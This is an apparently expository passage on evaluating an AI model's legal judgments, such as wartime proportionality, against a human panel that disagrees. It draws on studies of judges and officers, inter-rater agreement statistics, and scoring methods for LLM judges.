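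The panel should also include officers from more than one army, because nationality can affect their judgments. Some experts at the meeting had put the same hypothetical case to different armed forces and received radically different answers. Others stressed that allies develop a common understanding through shared policies and training. Another argument was that national policy should not change the legal standard, because an army that took more care to spare civilians would then face a stricter law than one that had always disregarded them.

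Differences in procedure can also cause disagreements that have nothing to do with values. The experts noted that American forces assess proportionality last, after taking all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Some European forces reportedly assess it early and then repeatedly. Unless a vignette states which precautions the attacker has taken, officers from different forces may make different assumptions about them.

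### One video, different panels

The police-chase study by Kahan and colleagues shows how much the make-up of a panel can matter. In March 2001, police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Harris fled, and about seven minutes later Officer Timothy Scott rammed the car, which crashed and left Harris paralysed from the neck down. Harris sued, and in 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Scott by eight votes to one, holding that video of the chase so discredited Harris's account that no reasonable jury could have believed it. The court put the video online for the public to watch.

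Kahan and colleagues drew their participants at random from an online panel of about 40,000 American adults. The sample was 51% male, 9% Hispanic and 6% African American, with a mean age of 47. Participants read the facts that both sides accepted, watched about six minutes of video and answered as if they were on the jury. Most agreed with the court, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police.

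Answers differed considerably by race and party. On the six-point scale for whether deadly force was justified, white participants averaged 4.55 and black participants 3.51, while Republicans averaged 4.82 and Democrats 4.07. Older people who learned to drive on two-lane country roads did not see less danger in Harris's driving, although Justice Stevens, who dissented, had suggested they would. City dwellers answered much like everyone else.

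Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict the answers of several imaginary jurors. Ron is a wealthy, conservative white man from Arizona who strongly favours hierarchy and individualism. Linda is a liberal black woman from Pennsylvania with a modest salary and strongly egalitarian and communitarian views. According to the model, 87% of people like Ron would find the use of force justified, compared with 36% of people like Linda. An AI that called it justified would therefore agree with a large majority of a panel of people like Ron, but with about a third of a panel of people like Linda.

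Ron and Linda are extreme cases, since each combines many characteristics that push in the same direction. All the measured characteristics together explained only about a tenth of the variation in answers about deadly force, so people within each group differed a great deal. The sample included only about 80 African Americans, and everyone answered alone, whereas real jurors might have changed one another's minds. Knowing about Harris's injuries may have affected participants' answers, but they all had the same information, so it does not easily explain the differences between groups.

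Kahan and colleagues argue that courts should not dismiss a minority's view of the facts as unreasonable when its members share experiences and values that lead them to it. Even a tester who rejects that argument should report each group's answers before combining them, because a single figure of 75% doesn't show whether the other 25% are scattered across the population or concentrated in one group.

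### A strike in four versions

In one example, an army division is fighting outside a town. An enemy command post on the ground floor of an apartment building is directing artillery fire at the division's soldiers, who cannot withdraw. The division commander can use a guided bomb that would almost certainly destroy the post and wreck the building. No smaller weapon is available, a ground raid could not reach the building, and a warning would let the enemy staff escape. The post will move tonight, and there will be no later chance to strike it. The question is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

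The four versions combine two levels of harm with two levels of advantage:

| Version | Expected civilian deaths | Effect on enemy artillery | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No direction for a day | Clear: not excessive |
| B | 25 | No direction for a day | Borderline |
| C | 1 | No direction for ten minutes, until a backup post takes over | Borderline |
| D | 25 | No direction for ten minutes, until a backup post takes over | Clear: excessive |

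In A and C the residents are in a shelter down the street and only a caretaker remains, while in B and D they are at home. The same families live in the building in every version, so the loss of homes stays constant. A and B differ only in the expected deaths, and A and C only in how long the strike would disrupt the artillery. A pilot group should check the labels before the main test.

A suitable panel would be 60 officers who have planned or approved strikes at a similar level of command, with 20 from each of three countries' armed forces. If the officers split evenly on a version, a random sample of 60 gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.13). That is enough to distinguish near-unanimity from an even split, but not a 60–40 split from a 50–50 one. Halving the margin would take 240 officers, which few testers could recruit. The margin for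 each national group of 20 is about 22 points, so the panel would show only large national differences. The real uncertainty is larger because officers who volunteer are not a random sample.

Each officer should read all four versions in random order, with unrelated cases in between so that the changed facts are less obvious. If each officer read only one version, the tester would need 240 people to get 60 answers per version. The model should receive the same text and answer options, with each version in a separate conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

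The tester should record four things from each officer:

- **Answer:** excessive, not excessive, or impossible to say without another fact, which the officer names.
- **Confidence:** how sure the officer is of the answer, from 0 to 100%.
- **Acceptable range:** whether a competent commander could lawfully decide the other way, and how many expected deaths would put approval beyond any competent commander, if nothing else changed.
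- **Reasons:** ratings of the harm and the advantage as low, medium or high, and the facts that decided the matter.

Officers should answer before they discuss the cases. The experts at the ICRC meeting observed that comparing views in training helps soldiers develop common yardsticks, so discussing the cases first could make the panel look more united than it is.

Suppose a colonel reads version B and answers "excessive" with 60% confidence, but accepts that a competent commander could approve the strike and puts the limit at 40 expected deaths. These answers show that the colonel would not fault a model for approving the strike, but a yes-or-no survey would have recorded only that the colonel was against it. Suppose the colonel also writes that a day without shelling matters little because the soldiers have deep bunkers. The vignette never mentioned bunkers, so the tester should state how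 well protected the soldiers are and run the case again.

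## Measuring how much human judges disagree

Suppose a model agrees with a typical officer on the panel 70% of the time on a set of strike vignettes. If the officers agree with one another 95% of the time, the model is far outside normal professional opinion. If they agree only 65% of the time, the model agrees with a typical officer more often than a fellow officer does. The tester therefore has to measure how often the officers agree with one another before interpreting the model's score.

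*Inter-rater agreement* is the statistical term for how much people agree when they judge the same cases independently. Measures of it usually correct for agreement by chance.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people agree. Suppose two officers judge 20 strikes:

| | Officer B: excessive | Officer B: not excessive |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer A: excessive** | 6 | 3 |
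| **Officer A: not excessive** | 3 | 8 |

The two officers agree on 14 of the 20 strikes, or 70%, but they would have agreed on some of these by chance. Each officer calls 9 of the 20 strikes excessive, or 45%. If both had answered at random in those proportions, they would both have said "excessive" 20.25% of the time (0.45 × 0.45) and both "not excessive" 30.25% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), for a total chance agreement of 50.5%.

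*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the remaining agreement that the two people achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" or "moderate", but these labels are conventions unrelated to what the law requires. Twenty strikes are also too few for a precise estimate, and a rough 95% interval around 0.39 runs from about 0 to 0.8.

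Kappa also depends heavily on which cases the tester includes. Suppose the same officers judge 20 more strikes, all clear cases, and agree that 10 are excessive and 10 are not. Their kappa rises from 0.39 to 0.70, although neither has changed their mind. Kappa can also fall when almost all the cases get the same answer. If the officers agree that 18 of 20 strikes are not excessive, and each objects to one strike that the other allows, they agree 90% of the time. Their kappa is still slightly below zero, because two officers who each object to one strike in 20 would agree 90.5% of the time by chance.

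A tester should report the raw percentage of agreement next to kappa, with separate figures for clear and borderline cases. A low kappa on the borderline cases does not discredit the panel, since the tester chose those cases because people disagree about them.

Cohen's kappa compares two people who judge all the same cases. *Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works for a panel of any size, even if some members skip some cases. It starts from disagreement:

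α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 20 strikes in the table, alpha is about 0.41. It differs slightly from kappa because it estimates chance agreement from both officers' pooled answers and adjusts for the small number of cases.

Alpha can also account for how far apart two answers are. If officers state the most civilian deaths a strike could justify, the usual version squares the gap between their answers, so limits of 10 and 12 add 4 to the disagreement, while limits of 10 and 40 add 900. Squaring is sensible for numbers, but one officer with an extreme limit can dominate the result, so the tester should also look at the individual answers.

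### Scholars, officers and the public on civilian deaths

The main evidence on proportionality in war comes from *Unreliable protection*, a 2020 study by Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and three colleagues. They recruited 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

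The researchers assessed the reliability of these judgments by checking whether people gave similar answers, changed their answers when the relevant facts changed, and resisted biases. The experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded well to the relevant facts, but they did not give similar answers.

Two officers can respond to a target's value in the same way and still disagree about many strikes. Suppose one would accept 5 civilian deaths to destroy a supply truck and 10 to destroy a radar, while the other would accept 40 and 80. Both double their limit for the more valuable target, but they disagree about every strike on the radar expected to kill between 11 and 80 civilians. A tester who checks only whether a model's answers rise and fall with an officer's would miss this gap.

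The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and says that Israeli officers were less tolerant of high civilian casualties than American officers. The officers came from only these two countries, so the study does not show whether either group is unusual compared with officers elsewhere.

Differences in judges' numbers can also overstate how much they disagree about decisions. Officers with limits of 30 and 60 deaths would both approve a strike expected to kill 5 civilians and both reject one expected to kill 100. They would disagree only about strikes expected to kill between 30 and 60. How often that happens depends on the strikes an army actually considers, which we can't learn from two scenarios.

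*In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), a later work by three of the researchers, draws the stronger conclusion that the wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character rather than from rules or results. An assessor would then presumably ask whether the commander decided as a conscientious person would, with real concern for the civilians, instead of looking for the correct number of deaths.

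Amichai Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security and democracy, argues that because experts and officers do not agree on how many civilian deaths are excessive, the law should focus on the process before an attack and on how the armed forces investigate harm to civilians afterwards. This approach is attractive for AI testing because a tester can check whether a model asked about other weapons or the time of day without settling that number. But it depends on people agreeing more about good procedure than about numbers, which a panel would have to confirm.

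Bohrer and Osiel would not treat the lack of convergence as a failure. They expect reasonable commanders to weigh competing considerations differently, even when the facts are fairly clear, and they describe the law as preferring flexibility to consistency. They differ from those who do see a failure on how much variation a standard can allow before it stops protecting anyone. If one commander's limit is twice another's, the rule still constrains both, but if it is fifty times the other's, civilians' safety depends mainly on who is in command.

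### Three kinds of disagreement

An agreement score does not show why people disagree. Suppose four officers state the most civilian deaths they would accept in two strikes, then judge one of the strikes again a month later:

| Officer | Command post | Ammunition depot | Command post, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 20 |

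Officer B is more lenient towards attackers than A, always allowing 10 more deaths. Officer C weighs the facts differently from A. C thinks the command post justifies more deaths than the depot, while A thinks the opposite. Officer D first gives the same answers as A but later changes one of them, although the case is the same.

Some judges are more lenient than others, and a single number per judge describes this easily, so the tester can report whether the model is stricter or more lenient than most of the panel. When judges weigh considerations differently, the tester should look at their reasons. The tester should not count day-to-day changes in a judge's scores as differences of opinion, because that makes the *permissible range* look wider than anyone believes it is.

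### Asylum judges in the same courthouse

American immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution may stay in the country, and they differ greatly in leniency. In large courts, clerks assign nearly all cases to judges at random. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by the data research organisation TRAC, explains that judges in the same court therefore get about the same mix of applicants if they hear enough cases. TRAC compares this with a medical trial that assigns drugs to patients at random.

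In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. In New York, judges' grant rates for applicants from a group of countries with many successful claims ranged from 6% to 91%, with an average of 52%.

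No two judges heard the same case, so nobody can calculate a kappa from these figures, but the figures do set a minimum for disagreement. If both Miami judges had decided the same 100 Colombian cases at their usual rates, the strict judge would have accepted 5 people and the lenient judge 88. Even if the lenient judge had accepted all 5 of the people the strict judge did, the two would have disagreed about the other 83.

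Two judges with the same grant rate do not necessarily agree. If each grants half their cases, they might agree on every applicant or on none. Comparing grant rates therefore shows differences in leniency but can miss differences in how judges weigh the evidence.

Comparisons between cities are less reliable. Chinese applicants succeeded 7% of the time in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, but the two courts may have received different kinds of claims. TRAC notes that nationality and access to a lawyer both strongly affect the outcome. Even within one courthouse, judges did not all see the same mix of cases, because some joined or retired partway through the period. That could explain a small gap but is very unlikely to explain one of 83 points.

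Many asylum cases depend on whether the applicant is telling the truth. That question has a right answer even if the judge cannot discover it, so we cannot attribute the whole 83-point gap to disagreement about what the law means. The figures also do not show which judges are mistaken. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate might be deciding cases fairly while many stricter colleagues are not. Matching the court's average therefore would not show that a model, or a judge, decides cases fairly.

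Agreement can also change over time. The agency that runs the immigration courts introduced more training, mentoring and supervision, and a 2009 evaluation found that disparities between judges had fallen somewhat. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reports that they had risen markedly again by 2016, after a growing backlog shifted officials' attention to speed. A tester who reuses an old panel's answers should check that people in the job still judge the same way.

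### Fifty judges and the same defendants

To see how people weigh facts, a researcher has to give them identical cases. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) did this with 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Over six weeks the judges received up to 30 presentence reports, the background files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, and said what sentence they would impose. Twenty of the files came from real cases of familiar types, with names and dates changed. Judges skipped any defendant they had sentenced in real life.

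Partridge and Eldridge concluded that "absence of consensus is the norm" among the judges. In one case in the extortion and racketeering category, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Dropping the extremes would still have left a wide range, because twelve judges chose 15 years or more and twelve chose 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases after the researchers set aside the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each.

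Time served would have varied less than the sentences, because prisoners could get parole. In the extortion case, the earliest possible release ranged from 1 year to 6 years and 8 months.

The judges knew that no real person would go to prison, so they may have thought less carefully than they do in court. But they all read the same file in each case, whereas in practice similar defendants may have files written by probation officers who see things differently. Partridge and Eldridge thought the sentences gave a reasonably good picture of real courtrooms. The judges disagreed roughly as much in the eight cases that nearly all of them would have found familiar as in the other twelve.

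Only about three of the 50 judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient, so they don't account for most of the disagreement. The researchers ranked the judges from 1 (most severe) to 50 in each of 13 cases. One judge always ranked between 1 and 11. But 29 judges had average ranks within three places of the middle, and 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and the ten most lenient in another. One of them, with an average rank of 27, gave the second most severe sentence in one case and the least severe in another.

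A tester who looked only at averages would have concluded that these judges largely agreed. A model may likewise match the panel's average strictness while being harsh in the cases where officers are lenient, and vice versa.

Partridge and Eldridge then tried to find out which facts the judges weighed differently. They wrote two versions of each of ten further cases and divided the judges at random between the versions. In one case, the defendant was addicted to heroin in one version and had no record of addiction in the other, and the median sentence was the same for both.

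In another case, about a heroin sale, the researchers asked the judges directly how addiction would have changed their sentence. Of 43 judges, 15 would have changed nothing, 5 would have reduced the sentence, 1 would have increased it and 12 would have sent the defendant for observation first. But the researchers found no sign that settling this disagreement would have brought sentences much closer together. The same was true of most other features they tested, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or stood trial.

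### The same person on another day

Partridge and Eldridge suggest that each judge could have given a rational and consistent explanation of their own sentences, though the explanations would have differed between judges. That may be true, but their data cannot confirm it. They deliberately excluded variation within one judge, such as the effects of mood, from their definition of disparity, and each judge sentenced each defendant only once. A judge who was harsh in one case and lenient in the next might have been applying a subtle theory of punishment, or might have been in a worse mood for the first case.

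A tester can separate the two only by repeating cases, for example by sending each officer a few of the same vignettes a month later, with new place names and in a different order. Officers who recognise a case may repeat their old answer from memory, so the unrelated cases around it matter even more than they did the first time.

Asking each officer to judge the same case twice shows how much agreement between officers is possible. Suppose every officer leans the same way on a borderline strike but has a 10% chance of answering the other way on any given day. An officer's answers on two different days will then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two different officers will also match 82% of the time, even though they have no lasting disagreement.

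If officers on a real panel give the same judgment on 82% of such strikes when they see them again, and agree with one another on 70%, then day-to-day changes in each officer's judgment could account for about 18 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement. Differences in leniency and in how officers weigh the considerations would account for the other 12. It would be unreasonable to require a model to agree with each officer more than 82% of the time, since officers match their own earlier judgments only that often.

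### Experience does not guarantee agreement

The sentencing study gives little reason to expect that replacing a divided panel with more experienced people will reduce disagreement. Of the 50 judges, the 32 who had joined the federal bench by August 1968 disagreed with one another about as much as the 18 who had joined since July 1971.

Judges in one New York district had to consult two colleagues before every real sentencing. All ten who took part in the study had done this for at least two years, but on their own they still gave the same bank robber sentences from 5 to 15 years. Discussion may have brought their real sentences closer together without giving them a common approach.

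Results from doctors who review colleagues' work are more encouraging but less informative. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of anesthetic mishaps. They agreed more than chance would predict about whether the care was appropriate, whether someone had made an error and whether better monitoring could have prevented the mishap. Their agreement did not seem to depend on their type of practice, their years of experience or whether they had reviewed mishaps before.

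The evidence of agreement is a p-value below 0.0001, which means that chance alone would very rarely produce a result like this, but not that the doctors agreed closely. If all 42 of them answered a yes-or-no question about all 48 reports, there would be so many pairs of answers that even agreement barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, would give a p-value that low. For an AI test, the size of the agreement matters much more than proof that it exists.

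The number of reviewers per case also matters. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) compared 7,533 pairs of reviews of hospital records by 127 doctors in New York State. That is enough to measure how often two doctors agree on average, but two opinions on one record cannot show whether the record is borderline. Two doctors drawn at random from an evenly split profession will agree half the time, so a matching pair could come from a profession that is unanimous or evenly split. A tester who wants to label individual cases needs many answers to each, even if that means using fewer cases.

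In a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues offer a reason why experience may not help. Experts tend to do well at predictable tasks that give them constant feedback, such as chess or weather forecasting. The next day, a forecaster learns whether it rained, but nobody can tell a judge that the sentence should have been 8 years, or a commander that 15 deaths were excessive but 12 would not have been. Wintle and colleagues also report that years of experience, specialism and colleagues' recommendations typically do not predict how accurate an expert will be under uncertainty.

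Expertise is still useful for recognising which facts matter, as the officers in *Unreliable protection* did.

### Does the panel share one answer?

Low agreement can mean that everyone is trying to give the same answer but some are better at it than others, or that the panel contains groups with different answers. *Cultural consensus analysis* is a method for distinguishing these cases without an answer key. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for anthropologists who study a culture from outside and do not know its correct answers.

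The basic model assumes that the panel shares one answer to each question. Each member knows that answer with some probability, called *competence*, and otherwise guesses. The model also assumes that members answer independently and that each member's competence is the same for every question.

Under these assumptions, two people match either because both know the answer or because a guess happens to coincide. On yes-or-no questions without a bias towards either answer, if their competences are D₁ and D₂, then:

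share of matching answers = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Rearranging this gives D₁D₂ = 2 × (share of matching answers) − 1. The tester can observe the share of matching answers, and so can work out each person's competence if there are three or more people.

Suppose officers A and B match on 86% of cases, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The two products that involve A, multiplied together and divided by the third, give A's competence squared. This is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. The tester can then give A's answers more weight than C's when estimating the shared answer to each question.

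With a large panel, the analyst makes a table of how much each pair of members agrees, then uses factor analysis to find a few patterns underlying it. If one shared set of answers explains the table, the strongest pattern should be much stronger than the next. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least three times as strong and that no member should have a negative competence.

The model visibly fails when a panel contains two camps. For example, a panel might have 30 officers who put their soldiers' lives first and 30 who put civilians first. On borderline strikes, officers in the same camp might agree 86% of the time, but officers in opposite camps only 30%. The product of competences for a pair from opposite camps would then be 2 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.40. This product cannot be negative if both people share an answer key and sometimes guess, so the assumption of one shared key must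 be wrong.

Clear cases can hide such a split. If a test contains 40 clear strikes and 10 borderline ones, near-unanimity on the 40 may dominate the analysis and make the panel appear to share one set of answers to all 50. The tester should also run the analysis on the borderline cases alone, and should write enough of them to get a stable result.

A panel can pass consensus analysis and still share an error. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested for one such error. They took 21 anesthesia cases and wrote a second version of each that changed only how badly the patient was hurt, to see whether this swayed doctors' judgments of the care. If reviewers all condemned careful treatment because the patient suffered permanent injury, they would agree closely. Consensus analysis would then rate them as highly competent,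 because it estimates what a group believes and defines "competence" as knowing the group's answer.

If the panel disagrees, the tester should first check whether officers filled gaps in a vignette with different assumptions, such as the colonel's assumption that the bunkers were deep. A structured second round can also help. Wintle and colleagues recommend methods such as the Delphi technique, in which people answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. These researchers think experts should estimate facts, not choose values, so the second round should focus on factual questions, such as how long the enemy would need to replace a command post. Disagreement that remains after the officers agree on the facts is more likely to be about values. The tester should keep the original answers, because some people may have changed theirs only to fit in.

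If the panel still divides into groups, the tester can repeat the analysis within each one. For example, if American officers share one set of answers and Israeli officers another, the tester can report which group the model resembles. If no groups emerge, there is no shared answer to estimate. The tester should then either score the model against the full spread of opinion, for example by checking whether it could replace an officer without its answers standing out, or test how it responds to the facts instead of testing its verdicts.

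A majority vote would restore an answer key, but an unreliable one. If 31 officers call a strike excessive and 29 do not, the answer flips if two of the 31 change their minds. That could easily happen by the following month on a panel whose members repeat their own answers only 82% of the time.

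## Scoring an AI against a panel that disagrees

Suppose nine officers read about a strike and choose between "lawful", "borderline" and "unlawful". Four answer "lawful", three "borderline" and two "unlawful". A model given the same case answers "borderline". It could get anything from zero to full marks, depending on how the tester compares its answer with the officers' answers.

Most available methods come from research on whether AI models can replace *annotators*, the people who label data for training and testing models. The replacement is often an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades the output of people or other models. The tasks in this research, such as rating films or spotting abusive comments, don't involve legal standards, but the statistical problem is the same.

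### Accuracy against the majority

The usual method reduces the panel's ratings of each item to a single *gold label*, normally the most common answer, and counts how often the model gives it. The gold label for the strike is "lawful", so a model that answers "borderline" scores zero. But five of the nine officers would also score zero. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that people disagree with the majority too, and that the highest score a person could reach depends on the task.

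Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give two reasons an item can have more than one correct answer. A task is *ambiguous* if it lacks the information needed to settle what it means, and *vague* if it does not specify where the boundary between answers lies. They illustrate ambiguity by asking whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War. A sentence of context would settle which meaning is intended, just as a tester can state in a strike vignette how deep the soldiers' bunkers are. But "excessive" is vague, and no extra facts about the strike will settle what counts as excessive.

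Guerdan and colleagues propose to count an answer as correct if it belongs to the item's *valid response set*, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. The two scores are:

usual score = share of items on which the model gives the gold label

true performance = share of items on which the model's answer is in the valid response set

In an experiment with randomly generated data, the usual score was lower than the true performance, and the gap grew as more items had several correct answers. This must happen whenever the gold label is valid, because accepting more answers as correct can only raise the model's score. But a majority can be wrong, as the *Bolitho* ruling recognised, and the usual score may then be too high.

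Testers can bound a model's true performance without knowing every valid answer. Suppose a model gives the gold label on 75 of 100 cases, and the tester estimates that 30 of the 100 have more than one valid answer. If the gold labels are all valid, the true performance is at least 75%, and it could be as high as 100% because all 25 mismatches might fall among those 30 cases. If the tester knows which 30 cases they are, and only 10 of the mismatches fall among them, the true performance is between 75% and 85%. Testers can roughly identify such cases by picking those on which the panel agreed least.

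### Collecting every acceptable answer

A better approach is to ask each panel member to mark every rating they consider reasonable (*response-set* rating) instead of picking just one (*forced choice*). *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating of an item is defensible. The paper shows that forced choice can then favour the wrong model, because people and models may pick different ratings even when they find the same ones acceptable.

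In an invented example, a panel of officers judges 100 strikes. For 60 borderline strikes, the officers would accept either "excessive" or "not excessive", but most pick "excessive" out of caution when they must choose. The other 40 strikes are clear, with 20 excessive and 20 not. Model P answers every clear case correctly but picks "not excessive" for all the borderline ones. Model Q answers "excessive" every time.

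| | Matches the officers' forced choice | Gives an answer the officers accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| **Model Q** | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

A tester who relies on forced choice will prefer Q to P, even though Q condemned 20 clearly lawful strikes and P made no mistake that any officer would object to.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that the usual forced-choice method selected LLM judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. The first version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), put the loss at 34%, based on five models and one dataset about toxic language.

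The first version also sets out how a person's views turn into a forced choice. Each person has a set of ratings they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. Inattention may change that set, and the person then has to pick one rating from it. Suppose nobody makes careless errors, and 20% of officers accept only "excessive", 20% accept only "not excessive" and 60% accept both. If nine in ten of those who accept both choose "excessive", the share choosing it is:

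0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74

Forced-choice data alone cannot show how many officers would accept the answer "not excessive". If 74% choose "excessive", the share who would accept "not excessive" could still be 80%, if most of those who chose "excessive" would accept either answer. It would be only 26% if every officer would accept only the answer they chose.

A tester can infer acceptable ratings from forced choices only by knowing how people choose when they accept several. Guerdan and colleagues assume that everyone who accepts the same ratings chooses between them in the same way. This is doubtful for a panel drawn from several armies, since one army may train its officers to refuse in unclear cases and another may not. It is safer to ask each officer directly which ratings they find acceptable.

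The nine officers might answer like this:

| First choice | Officers | What else they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 4 | Borderline (2 officers) |
| Borderline | 3 | Lawful (2 officers), unlawful (1 officer) |
| Unlawful | 2 | Borderline (1 officer) |

Six officers accept "lawful", six accept "borderline" and three accept "unlawful", with some accepting more than one answer. If an answer passes when at least half the panel accepts it, only "lawful" and "borderline" pass. If the cutoff is a third, all three pass. Guerdan and colleagues treat such cutoffs as policy decisions. The law doesn't set one either, since the responsible body of opinion in *Bolam* need not be a majority. A tester should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing the model's answers and report how a different cutoff would change the result.

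### Script concordance scoring

Medical educators have their own way of giving credit for minority answers. In a *script concordance test*, a student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learns something new, such as that the chest pain gets worse when the doctor presses on the ribs. The student rates how much this strengthens or weakens the diagnosis, typically on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors has already answered the same questions, and each answer earns:

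credit = number of panel members who chose it / number who chose the most popular answer

Researchers have given these tests to AI models as well as to students. For the nine officers' answers, the formula gives "lawful" a score of 4/4 = 1, "borderline" 3/4 = 0.75 and "unlawful" 2/4 = 0.5. This seems fairer than giving "borderline" zero when a third of the panel chose it.

Critics in medical education have pointed out a serious flaw, which is that people can score well by always choosing the middle of the scale. In this example, a model that answers "borderline" without reading the case earns 0.75. An officer picked at random from the panel earns about 0.81 on average. With three cases, the model can even overtake the officers:

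| Case | Officers' answers (lawful, borderline, unlawful) | Credit for "borderline" | Average officer's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| **Mean** | | **0.83** | **0.78** |

A model that always answered "lawful" would average only 0.63 on these cases. The middle answer scores higher because officers who lean either way often choose it, so it rarely scores zero.

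Clear cases help expose a model that always answers "borderline". If all nine officers call a strike unlawful, that answer gets no credit. The tester should also publish, for each possible answer, the score a model would get by always giving it, so readers can see how much the tested model gained by reading the cases. Even then, concordance credit measures popularity, so a model can get some credit for matching one careless officer and none for a sound answer that nobody on a small panel chose.

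### Comparing whole distributions

To test whether a model's answers vary as people's do, the tester can compare the model's full distribution of answers with the panel's. The nine officers split 44% lawful, 33% borderline and 22% unlawful. The tester can get the model's distribution by asking it about the same case many times, or by asking it once to estimate how officers would divide.

A simple measure is *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Suppose the model estimates a split of 50%, 30% and 20%:

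(|0.44 − 0.50| + |0.33 − 0.30| + |0.22 − 0.20|) / 2 ≈ 0.06

A distance of 0 means identical distributions, and 1 means no overlap. A model that puts everything on "borderline" has a distance of 0.67, so the strategy that does well under concordance scoring does badly here.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers. Compared with the panel, one model might shift a ninth of the answers from "lawful" to "borderline", while another shifts a ninth from "lawful" to "unlawful". Both have a distance of 0.11. *Earth mover's distance* multiplies each shifted share by the number of steps it moves, so the second model's distance is twice the first's.

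A small panel only roughly represents what officers in general think. With nine officers, the 95% margin of error around 44% is about 32 percentage points, so a model could be far from the panel and still match the profession. The tester can estimate how much of the distance is due to chance by repeatedly splitting the panel in half at random and comparing the halves. It is unreasonable to require a model to be closer to the panel than the halves are to each other, after adjusting for the halves' smaller size.

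Matching a distribution is also only as useful as the distribution itself. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) object that this approach assumes that the raters resemble the people whose views matter and that their ratings contain no errors. If a tenth of the officers misread the file, a model that perfectly matches the distribution of their ratings also reproduces their mistakes.

### Competing with each member of the panel

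None of the methods so far includes a rule for deciding whether the model has done well enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, supply one by comparing the model with each person on the panel in turn. It works as follows:

1. Set one officer aside.
2. On each case, count how many of the remaining officers gave the same answer as the model, and how many gave the same answer as the officer set aside. Whichever has more matches wins the case, and if they have the same number, both win.
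3. Calculate the share of cases that the model wins and the share that the officer wins.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the officer's share minus a margin, ε (epsilon).
5. Repeat this for every officer, with a correction for running many tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model answers "borderline" on the strike case and the tester sets aside an officer who answered "lawful". The remaining eight officers are split three, three and two. The model and the officer who was set aside each match three of them, so they tie, which counts as a win for both. If the tester instead sets aside an officer who answered "unlawful", the model matches three of the remaining eight and the officer matches only one. The model also ties with any officer who answered "borderline". It therefore doesn't lose to any officer on this case, although the majority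 method gave it zero. An answer of "lawful" wouldn't lose to any officer either, while "unlawful" would lose to four and tie with five.

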